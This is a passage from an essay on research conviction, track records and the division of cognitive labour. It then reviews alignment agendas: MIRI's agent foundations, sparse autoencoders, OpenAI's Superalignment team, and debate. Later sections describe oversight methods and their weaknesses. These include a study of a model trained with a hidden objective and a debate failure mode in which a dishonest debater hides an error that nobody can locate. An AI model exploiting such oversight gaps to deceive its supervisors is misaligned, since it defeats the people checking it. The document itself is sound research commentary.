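| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

The authors' favourites got about twice as many citations as their least favourites. Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict impact better than reviewers do. For accepted papers, this seems to depend on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors had ranked first but reviewers had scored below their other submissions. Leaving it out of the comparison of 280 authors would cut the citation gap between the authors' favourites and least favourites from 13.5 to about 10, and raise the same gap for reviewers from 8 to about 11. The evidence that authors predict better is more convincing for rejected papers.

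Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the top choice of at least one author. This is better than chance, but less striking than it sounds, because most authors had only a few papers to rank and up to half of all the papers could have been somebody's top choice.

Both surveys covered finished papers, whose authors had already seen the results. No published study seems to have recorded machine learning researchers' confidence in a direction before they had results and then followed all of them, including those who gave up. The survey by Rastogi and colleagues is probably the closest, but it covered a wait of less than four months.

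Research on businesses comes closer to measuring the kind of conviction at issue here. In a study published in 1988, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg asked 2,994 new business owners about their prospects. Of these, 81% put their chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third said ten in ten. Poorly prepared founders were as optimistic as well-prepared ones. This suggests their optimism was a bad guide to their prospects, though the researchers didn't compare the odds owners gave with what happened to each business.

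Thomas Åstebro and his colleagues studied inventors who had asked a Canadian programme to assess their ideas. About half of those advised to stop kept spending time on their invention, and about a third kept spending money on it. The more optimistic inventors were more likely to continue. Hardly any of the inventions with the worst ratings reached the market, so most of this persistence was probably wasted. The assessors had seen many similar products and their advice was quite reliable, but nobody could have given Geoffrey Hinton an equally reliable assessment of neural networks in 1975.

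### Whether a past winner deserves trust on the next bet

A researcher who has been right once might deserve more trust than a stranger, but a study of physicists found that a breakthrough wasn't a sign that they had learned how to produce more. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examined the careers of 2,887 physicists, measuring each paper by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence, and the papers after it were no better cited, on average, than the ones before.

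Some physicists did consistently better than others, however. Sinatra and colleagues describe the citations a paper gets as

citations = Q × p

where Q is a fixed number for each scientist and p varies randomly from paper to paper. Q was quite stable. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the difference between the first and second halves of the career was within the range expected from chance in 95% of cases. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of Q was 0.21 and the variance of p was 0.93, so the person accounted for 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variation between papers. The other 82% was luck, or at least something that changed with every paper.

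These numbers imply that a physicist whose Q is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times as many citations as an average physicist with the same luck. If each publishes one paper, the higher-Q physicist's paper will get more citations only 63% of the time. If each publishes ten, the higher-Q physicist will have the higher average log citation count 86% of the time.

They also show how much a past success should raise expectations of the next paper:

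- if all that is known about a physicist is one paper with ten times the typical number of citations, the best guess for the next paper is about 1.5 times the typical number
- if 20 papers have averaged twice the typical number, the best guess is about 1.8 times

A long record of moderately good work is therefore a better sign than one spectacular paper. The first estimate is also too generous for famous researchers, because it assumes a randomly chosen paper, while famous researchers are known for the best of their many papers.

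Q doesn't measure research taste either. In the model, everyone draws projects from the same pool, and scientists with a high Q get more citations from them. But a physicist who consistently chose better problems would also have a high Q, as would one who ran a better laboratory, and we can't tell the two apart from citations alone. Sinatra and colleagues add that Q might reflect education or the scientist's institution, and that the mathematics would be the same if it did. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) repeats this warning and adds that, in experimental music markets, people's influence on one another can separate success from quality. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model in which scientists cite papers at random and copy some of their references could produce the same pattern even without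 differences in talent.

The sample has survivorship bias too. Sinatra and colleagues started with 236,884 physicists but kept only those who had published regularly for at least 20 years, and they acknowledge that these physicists had survived many rounds of selection. Their main findings also held in six other disciplines and under looser rules for inclusion. But people who bet everything on one idea and left science when it failed would have too few papers to show up in data like these. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) lined up academics' careers by the year they got tenure and found one exception to the random timing of the best paper.

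Good work seems to come in runs. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied 20,040 scientists and found that a scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come one after the other as in a random order. The paper fits a model in which a scientist's papers are usually of one typical quality but are better for a limited period. About 90% of the scientists had such a period, and most of those had only one. The period could start at any point in a career and typically lasted four or five years. Scientists didn't publish more papers during it.

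Someone who has just had a success may therefore be in the middle of a streak, which is a reason to trust them slightly more over the next few years, but an observer can't tell when the streak has ended. Several good papers in a row may also come from one good idea or one productive collaboration, and Liu and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. If the cause is usually a single idea, a streak is weak evidence about the person's next idea. The study's data also over-represent people with long, productive careers.

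Researchers who make a new bet often move to a new subject, and the evidence on whether they stay successful is mixed. *Become a better you* (2021) found that scientists who changed direction more had larger increases in citations. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral students who had switched fields were less likely to graduate and no more likely to have exceptional impact. Established scientists can wait for a promising reason to move, which may explain much of the difference. Neither study looked specifically at people whose contrarian bet had just succeeded.

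A good record, especially across many projects, is a reason to expect somewhat better work from a person, but a much weaker reason to believe them when they say an unpopular direction is right.

### Funding that tolerates early failure

Researchers may be able to take long shots without much conviction if their funder is patient. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared biologists funded by the NIH with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation. NIH grants had short review cycles and goals fixed in advance, and scientists who missed those goals could easily lose their grants. Howard Hughes gave its investigators long-term, flexible support. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

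The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chose its investigators for their promise, so comparing them with scientists in general would have been unfair. According to Slate, the study followed investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with winners of other prestigious early-career awards. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled the investigators, then compared how each group's output changed over time. The investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the award winners, and their research moved in more novel directions. The version published in 2011 also reports that they had more flops.

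This is fairly good evidence that patience encourages people to take risks that sometimes succeed, but the method can correct only for recorded differences. The foundation's selectors may have noticed something in these scientists that didn't show in their publication lists, and the appointment brought prestige as well as time. The extra flops are some evidence against the idea that the foundation had simply picked better scientists, since better scientists doing the same kind of work should have had fewer of them.

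## Why a field may gain from overconfident researchers

Even if an observer can learn little from researchers' conviction, a field might need people who have it. Suppose every researcher weighed the evidence in the same sensible way. They would probably all choose the most promising direction, and if it failed, nobody would have tried anything else. Philosophers of science have studied this problem with simple mathematical models, which give good support for spreading people across directions but weaker support for overconfidence, because there are other ways to spread them.

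### Twenty chemists and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can either study X-ray images or build models by guesswork. The chemists all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays and never find the structure.

The argument depends on how the chance of success grows as more people join. In one version, n people using a method succeed with probability

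p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly extra people help. The first few people make the most difference. Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.2, and p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for model building. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both work, so their chances add up.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | X-rays succeed | Models succeed | Either succeeds |
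|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% | 0% | 58.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 57.0% | 19.0% | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 54.6% | 23.9% | 78.5% |

The best split is 12 and 8. The twentieth chemist to use X-rays adds only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first to build models would add 5.4. A group of four or fewer chemists does best if all of them use X-rays.

Kitcher thinks scientific fields have benefited from such minorities. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift. The theory was eventually accepted, so using it as the only example would introduce survivorship bias. But Kitcher also approves of Joseph Priestley, who kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly released, after nearly all chemists had abandoned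 it. Nobody can tell in advance which stubborn minorities will turn out to be right, so anyone who wants a field to have them has to want the ones that turn out to be wrong too.

### Credit for being first

Researchers can split up between methods even when they judge the odds correctly. Kitcher supposes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize. If all 20 chemists use X-rays, each has a 2.9% chance of winning, but one who switches to building models has a 5.4% chance. Others will follow until 15 are using X-rays and 5 are building models, at which point each has about a 3.8% chance and nobody gains by switching. The field's chance of success is then 76%, nearly the best possible, even though each chemist was only after the prize.

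Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first, and little or none to anyone close behind. Strevens argues that this helps society by spreading researchers efficiently across research programmes. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, explain that scientists in his model weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they could expect if it succeeded, so more of them join the promising programmes, but not all do.

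When Patel asked Ilya Sutskever what a company would gain from running many copies of him, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, "because you want people who think differently rather than the same." He also thought that AI agents that could see one another's work would tend to choose different approaches, because competition gives them a reason to. If 20 copies of the chemist with the best judgement each chose a method independently, they would all use X-rays, and most of them would add almost nothing.

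The prize works this well only if researchers know what everyone else is doing and how likely each project is to succeed. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) tested this with 500 simulated scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, each rewarded for how much they added to a project's chance of success. When every scientist could see what all the others were working on, they divided themselves well between the projects. As each scientist saw fewer of the others, more chose the easier project, until nobody worked on the harder one.

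Muldoon and Weisberg also let the scientists disagree about how hard the projects were. On its own, this made the division of labor somewhat worse. But when scientists could see only a few of their colleagues, disagreement sometimes improved it, because some people underestimated the difficulty of the harder project and so worked on it. This is a small example of overconfidence helping a field, though only by partly cancelling another error.

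Credit also works differently in practice than in the model. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a study by Hill and Stein of more than 1,600 races to publish the same finding. Papers that came second got 21% fewer citations over five years, but were only 2.6% less likely to be published. If runners-up still get most of the credit, researchers have less reason to avoid a crowded project. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Strevens's argument relies on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the priority rule discourages people from checking. Rubin and Schneider add that credit spreads by word of mouth, so it can go to the better-known person. James Sakoda published computer models of segregation before Thomas Schelling did, but most people call them Schelling models.

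A prize may also fail to get anyone to go first. In another version of Kitcher's model, a method makes little progress until enough people have joined. Suppose there are 30 chemists, and each method needs ten people to reach its full chance of success, which is again 60% for X-rays and 30% for building models. While everyone uses X-rays, each chemist has a 2% chance of the prize. One who leaves alone to build models has only a 0.8% chance, but if five leave together, each has a 3% chance. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving the whole group. Conviction probably helps most here, since a strong believer might start building models, and perhaps recruit others, when a prize-seeker would stay with X-rays.

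### Keeping an option alive

Kitcher's chemists agree on the odds from the start. In 2010 the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in which researchers have to learn them. It works like this:

1. Each researcher starts with a random opinion about the success rates of two methods.
2. Each uses whichever method they think is better 1,000 times and counts the successes.
3. They share the results with the colleagues they are connected to.
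4. Everyone updates their opinions using Bayes' theorem and chooses again, for up to 10,000 rounds.

A researcher's opinion of a method consists of two numbers, which act as imaginary counts of past successes and failures. Someone who starts with 3 successes and 1 failure expects the method to work 75% of the time. If it then works in 5 out of 10 trials, the totals become 8 and 6, and the estimate falls to 57%. A more stubborn researcher who started with 300 and 100 would still estimate 74% after the same trials.

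Some bad luck can lead everyone to drop the better method. Researchers who overrate a method will use it and discover their mistake, but if they underrate it, they stop using it, so no new results arrive to correct them. Zollman made it easy to wrongly drop the better method by setting the two success rates only 0.1 percentage points apart, while chance alone typically shifts the success rate in a batch of 1,000 trials by about 1.6 points.

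Zollman found that groups in which everyone saw all the results settled on a method fastest but were most likely to choose the wrong one, because one batch of bad results could mislead everyone at once. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable, because some researchers would miss the bad results, keep using the better method, and eventually persuade the others to return to it.

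Strong initial opinions can protect a well-connected group in the same way. Zollman also ran the model with starting numbers of up to 7,000, so that the average initial opinion carried as much weight as seven batches of a researcher's own results. The fully connected groups did best, because their members kept their opinions despite unlucky early results but eventually saw enough evidence to change their minds. The ring did worse than before, because its stubborn members saw few results and often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

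A field therefore benefits from disagreement only if the disagreement eventually ends. Zollman calls this transient diversity. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other things that help groups solve problems work by maintaining this kind of diversity, including individuals' reluctance to change what they do. But Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that the same mechanisms can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that is already successful. Researchers whom no evidence could persuade would be a bad source of diversity, because their disagreement would never end.

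### When the benefit disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a much wider range of settings. It mainly used an earlier version of Zollman's model, in which researchers already know one method's success rate, but found similar results with the 2010 version. For ten researchers, the ring's advantage in reliability was under 2 percentage points when the methods' success rates differed by 1 point, and it disappeared when they differed by 2.5 points or more.

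Larger groups also had less to gain from limited sharing. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between the methods, fully connected groups chose correctly 99.1% of the time, compared with 100% for the ring. But they took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for the ring. Sharing less helps only when learning is hard, either because the methods are nearly equal, there are few researchers, or each collects little data.

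Other models produce different results. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (2016) simulates researchers exploring arguments for and against rival theories, and in it sharing more information generally seems to help. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that we should be less confident that limiting communication helps real fields.

Their objection does less to weaken the case for stubbornness. All the models they discuss still needed transient diversity, and they think stubborn researchers are a better source of it than ignorance, since stubborn researchers can still use all the data. But they also recommend exploratory researchers. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, people normally use the method with the better record but sometimes try the other, so both keep getting tested without anyone overrating either. When people explored often enough, fully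 connected groups did better than rings.

It's hard to say whether AI research falls within the range where stubbornness helps. Early results on a new direction are often scarce and noisy, which suggests that it does. But in Zollman's original setting, choosing the wrong method means one fewer success in a thousand trials, whereas giving up neural networks for good would have set the field back enormously. The success rates in his model also never change, whereas neural networks did better as computers and datasets improved. Researchers in 1998 could have measured the success rates of neural networks and support vector machines perfectly and still dropped neural networks, which later won. That possibility is another reason to keep some people on a losing method, one that Zollman's model doesn't include.

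Overconfidence leads researchers to try different approaches only if they are overconfident about different things. Zollman gives his simulated researchers random opinions, so they make different mistakes. Real researchers share teachers, funders and fashions, so they are more likely to make the same ones. If all 20 chemists were overconfident about X-rays, they would be even less likely to try anything else.

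### What the field wants and what a member should believe

The best split for the field has eight chemists building models, even though they have only a 24% chance of success. Each of the eight can have a good reason to work on models and should still expect to fail. If they all thought their chance was 90%, the field would benefit just as much from their work, but they would all be badly mistaken. A field's need for someone to work on a direction is not evidence that the direction is right.

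A researcher with an unpopular idea may hear that science needs stubborn minorities and become more certain that the idea will work. The argument should make them more willing to work on it, but it shouldn't change their estimate of its chances.

Philosophers distinguish between believing a theory and pursuing it. Kitcher considers whether this distinction dissolves the problem, since everyone could believe the better-supported theory while some people pursued the other. He replies that someone who only wants to hold true beliefs themselves should also pursue the better-supported theory, because work on a theory that is probably false is likely to produce more falsehoods. Pursuing the other theory makes sense for someone who wants credit or cares about what the whole community learns. Most researchers probably have at least one of these motives, so Kitcher's objection doesn't seem to rule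 out pursuing a theory while admitting that it is probably false.

It is less clear whether people can work wholeheartedly for years on something they expect to fail. Sutskever relies on his top-down belief to keep him debugging, but honest odds can also justify quite a lot of it. Suppose a researcher gives an idea a 30% chance of being right, and because of bugs an early experiment would fail 60% of the time if the idea is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. After one failure, the chance that the idea is right is

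0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 24%

That is hardly a reason to quit if success would be valuable enough. After five independent failures, the probability would be 9%, and the researcher might reasonably stop. Someone who started at 95% would still be at 82% after the same failures.

Sutskever's description of his own company fits this approach. He told Patel that he had some ideas he thought were promising and wanted to "see if they are indeed promising or not", and he called the company an attempt. He could still hold a top-down belief if he is confident that something of the kind must work but much less sure about his own version.

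People can also work hard on ideas they didn't choose, as the researchers in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang did for about a hundred hours each. But that is far less than ten years, and they knew when the project would end. A researcher could set a similar end point by committing to an idea for two years and writing down beforehand which results would justify a third year.

Researchers may find it harder to stay honest about their odds in front of other people. A researcher who tells funders and students that an idea has a 24% chance of working will often compete with someone who promises that theirs will work. If the confident one usually wins, a field will fill with overconfident people whether or not they benefit it, though funders who tolerate failure could reduce the pressure to exaggerate.

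## How alignment agendas have fared

In December 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, announced that the main research programme it had started three years earlier had largely failed. MIRI is the first case here because organisations rarely judge their own work so bluntly. The others are sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading what goes on inside a neural network; OpenAI's Superalignment team; and debate, a way of supervising AI systems by having them argue with each other. For each case, this section covers what its backers claimed at the start, what would have counted as success, what they found, and who decided to continue or stop.

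### MIRI's mathematics of agents

MIRI has had two easily confused research programmes. It turned to the first, Agent Foundations, in 2013. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and may have to predict its own behaviour. Textbook theory treats an agent as separate from its environment, as a chess player is separate from the board, so the researchers looked for mathematics that could describe an agent within its environment. One of their best-known results, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

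The second programme began in 2017. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote that it sought new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the outset. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their weights. The new methods didn't have to compete with machine learning on speed or cost. Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die out soon, and that some hoped it would eventually help them attack every basic alignment problem. He also guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in it, so the bet was contrarian by its backers' own account.

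Soares measured success by "deconfusion", which he described as being able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a good student can now handle. This is real progress, but people can feel less confused and still be wrong. Soares said MIRI had ideas about which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but he didn't list them. He conceded that the case rested mostly on abstract arguments for the moment. In the same post, he announced that MIRI would keep most new results private, partly in case they helped others build more powerful AI. He expected that MIRI would lose useful criticism from other scientists as a result, and that donors would find the work harder to judge.

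Soares supported the approach with examples from the history of science. Michael Faraday explored electromagnetism by following intuitions he could hardly express, and James Clerk Maxwell later turned them into a few equations. Soares thought history showed that such insights regularly come from small communities. But these examples are subject to survivorship bias, so he couldn't tell from them how often the approach works.

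MIRI did publish some forecasts. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists how much progress its researchers had predicted each year, from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and how much they later thought they had made:

| Research area (predicted → judged) | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about mathematics, and learning about a world one is part of | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 |
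| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| Trusting a smarter successor | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Tolerating errors | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| Specifying values | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 |

Eight of the 15 predictions were exactly right, and the average error was 0.93 points. Predicting 3 every time would have given an average error of 1.13, so the forecasters had a little skill. They also weren't too optimistic, since they predicted an average score of 2.4 and gave themselves 2.7. But MIRI's researchers were scoring their own work, and a high score meant they had an important result, which isn't the same as being closer to safe AI. The scores also left out research that MIRI didn't expect to make public soon, which probably includes most of the 2017 programme.

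In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares explained that the 2017 programme had failed in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. This was partly because the work was going too slowly given how soon they thought human-level AI might arrive. He didn't know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was flawed. Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue the work.

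This was an honest account, but it records two people's loss of confidence rather than a failed test. Whether anyone else should try again depends on whether the theory was flawed or the team carried out a good idea badly. Outsiders couldn't tell which, because MIRI had kept the technical details private.

Agent Foundations ended at MIRI for a different reason. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The Agent Foundations team left that June. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that such work could produce significant results in time, though the newsletter also praised what the team had done. An early commenter asked for a post-mortem.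 Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and had set up a page for small donations.

Two years later, the agenda again had a well-funded home at Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches to alignment at once. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and need for computing power. Demski and four colleagues now work there. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen says they joined partly to see whether AI can speed up their research, and concedes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon. The bet on Agent Foundations is therefore still undecided. MIRI's leaders gave up on it mainly because of their views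 about timing, and an outsider can infer very little from those views about whether the mathematics is any good.

Defenders of Agent Foundations think it has already achieved a lot. In a discussion of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee called it a "slam dunk" whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee said a later research push, dated there to 2020 and 2021, had produced essentially nothing but was still "absolutely the right bet". A losing bet can still have been the right one, but showing this requires knowing the odds beforehand. The employee added that MIRI's estimates of whether projects will work out seem well calibrated, but gave no figures. A reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets but didn't get one.

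Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends doing this research without experiments. The powerful agents that the theory concerns don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation before anyone had built a modern computer, so Altair thinks the same could be possible for agents. One commenter objected that people hear about the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and never about the far larger amount that didn't. Another answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few successes like Turing's may be valuable enough to justify the failures. Both points seem right. The second is a good reason for someone to do the research, but it doesn't help us judge whether this theory is on the right track.

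### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network is doing by looking inside it. If they could do this well, they might catch a model planning to deceive people before it did so. Individual neurons were the natural place to look, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed how this could happen. A network can represent more features, or meaningful properties of its input, than it has neurons, as long as only a few are present at a time.

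For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own pattern of activity:

- the first feature is (1, 0)
- the second is (−0.5, 0.87)
- the third is (−0.5, −0.87)

If the neurons' values are (−1, 1.74) and only one feature is present, it must be the second, at strength 2. But the first neuron takes part in all three features, so anyone who studied it alone would be confused.

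A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features from a real network. It is a small second network that takes the activity x of one layer and computes

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

where f is a long list of feature strengths, x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them, and W, V, b and c are numbers learned in training. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises every active feature, with λ controlling the strength of the second penalty. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each pattern of activity using a few of its thousands of features. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

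Early results were impressive. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. People found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Their employer, Anthropic, said the main obstacle to interpreting large models was now engineering rather than science. The following year, Anthropic researchers extracted millions of features from a commercial model. When they turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to claim to be the bridge.

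Researchers had not agreed on what would count as success, though. A feature with a clear name might still be useless, and the features left out a lot of information. When OpenAI's researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation.

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind directly tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that differed from those used in training. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, March 2025) compared them with linear probes, a much simpler method that takes a weighted sum of the network's activity and learns the weights from labelled examples. The probes were nearly perfect,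 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on unfamiliar prompts, and further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the network's activity also did worse, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding useful information.

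The team then made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, even though it had invested heavily in them and released a large public collection the year before. It had also chosen a test that a simple rival method could win. But the test covered mainly one task, which suited probes because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples.

Peng and colleagues made this point in their reply, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). An exercise at Anthropic provides some evidence for it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, in some cases with help from sparse autoencoders, and the team without access failed. Because the successful teams also had the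 training data, it is unclear how much the autoencoders helped. Anthropic kept developing related methods after DeepMind had cut back. Two capable groups made different decisions based on much the same public evidence, which suggests that it wasn't decisive.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Nanda and colleagues, extended the argument beyond autoencoders. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards problems that matter for safety, starting with simple methods and using tasks to check their progress. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that full understanding was still worth pursuing and that the field had made real progress towards it. Nanda's approach gives researchers much faster feedback, but it could also make them abandon a method that needs ten years of work before it beats a simple probe. Neural networks also needed years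 of work before they beat their rivals.

The premise behind sparse autoencoders might also be wrong or overstated. Some neurons may seem to mix unrelated concepts only because their positive and negative activity mean different things. In the toy example above, reading the first neuron's positive and negative values separately would single out the first feature, though the other two would still share the negative values.

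A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time could still serve different concepts on different occasions, roughly as the theory of superposition predicts. But if most neurons turned out to serve mainly one concept, researchers would have spent several years building tools to separate concepts that were less mixed together than they thought. Neither side of the 2025 argument about whether autoencoders were useful would then have been clearly right, because both had largely assumed that neurons mix concepts.

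### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it at large scale to do most of the remaining work. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed, but was optimistic that a concentrated effort could achieve it. A four-year deadline is unusually specific for an alignment agenda, though OpenAI didn't say who would judge whether the team had met it.

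The team's best-known experiment asked whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, as people would have to do with superintelligence. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model's imperfect answers to train GPT-4, and measured

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where the ceiling is how well GPT-4 does when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 84%, it has recovered 80% of the gap. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, the usual recovery on language tasks was about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers. The method did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task at the heart of RLHF. Burns and colleagues also warned that a superhuman model might find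 human errors easier to imitate than GPT-4 found those of a small model. This was a promising first result on a problem that would need many more.

In May 2024, ten months after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI, and his AGI readiness*, Fortune then reported that the team never received its promised 20%. The promise was somewhat ambiguous about timing, so OpenAI could have supplied most of the computing power late in the four years. But Leike's complaint and Fortune's report suggest that the team was short of computing power from early on.

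None of this shows whether the plan was right. The team lost its leaders and its institution before the idea had a proper test, and the original deadline doesn't fall until July 2027, but a fully funded team might have failed as well. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued similar work there, and Resolution is now betting heavily on automated research. Resolution's launch announcement says that if human-level AI is possible, then by definition so is AI that can do alignment research, but that it may not arrive before such systems become misaligned. It also points out that mistakes are hard to catch in work that relies on research taste.

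OpenAI still pays for alignment work outside the company. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a grant of about £5.6 million to a fund for outside research, partly in case the dominant methods don't scale as expected. That is a good reason to fund outside work, though the sum is small for OpenAI.

MIRI's leaders stopped their 2017 programme because they had lost hope in the research, while Superalignment's leaders left OpenAI, which by Leike's account wasn't supporting the work properly. A list of alignment agendas that recorded only whether each still existed would count both as failures and leave out this difference.

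### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people. Two copies of a system, each rewarded for winning, argue for different answers, and a person decides which made the more truthful and useful case. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, making honesty the best strategy.

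To see why this could work, suppose an answer rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, down to a million basic facts. Nobody can check them all, but a debater who says the answer is wrong has to name one of the ten claims as false, then one of the ten beneath it, until the dispute reaches a single fact that the judge can check. With perfect debaters, a judge who could otherwise check only fairly short proofs could settle a far larger class of problems, known in computer science as PSPACE.

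The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels, which the debaters took turns choosing. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This was encouraging, but the task was very simple and the debaters couldn't mislead the judge with a clever argument. Irving and his co-authors said that experiments were still needed to find out whether people judge well enough.

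OpenAI soon ran debate experiments with people. Irving told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that he had hired Beth Barnes to study debates about physics problems, with judges who didn't know the answers. Barnes kept finding ways for the dishonest debater to win and changing the rules to prevent them, until she found one she couldn't prevent. The dishonest debater would give a long, plausible argument containing an error that neither side could locate. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake would point to it.

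Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. An honest debater who attacks a step at random has a 1% chance of choosing the flawed one. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every argument that might hide an error, because that would also rule out long arguments that are correct. The original theory avoided the problem by assuming perfect debaters, who always know where the flaw is. Irving thinks any method in which AI systems help supervise others could have the same problem.

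Researchers have also tested whether debate helps judges in practice, mostly with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't:

| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Comparison | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People | People | One adviser, who may be lying | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | AI models | AI models | No help | 48% | 76% |
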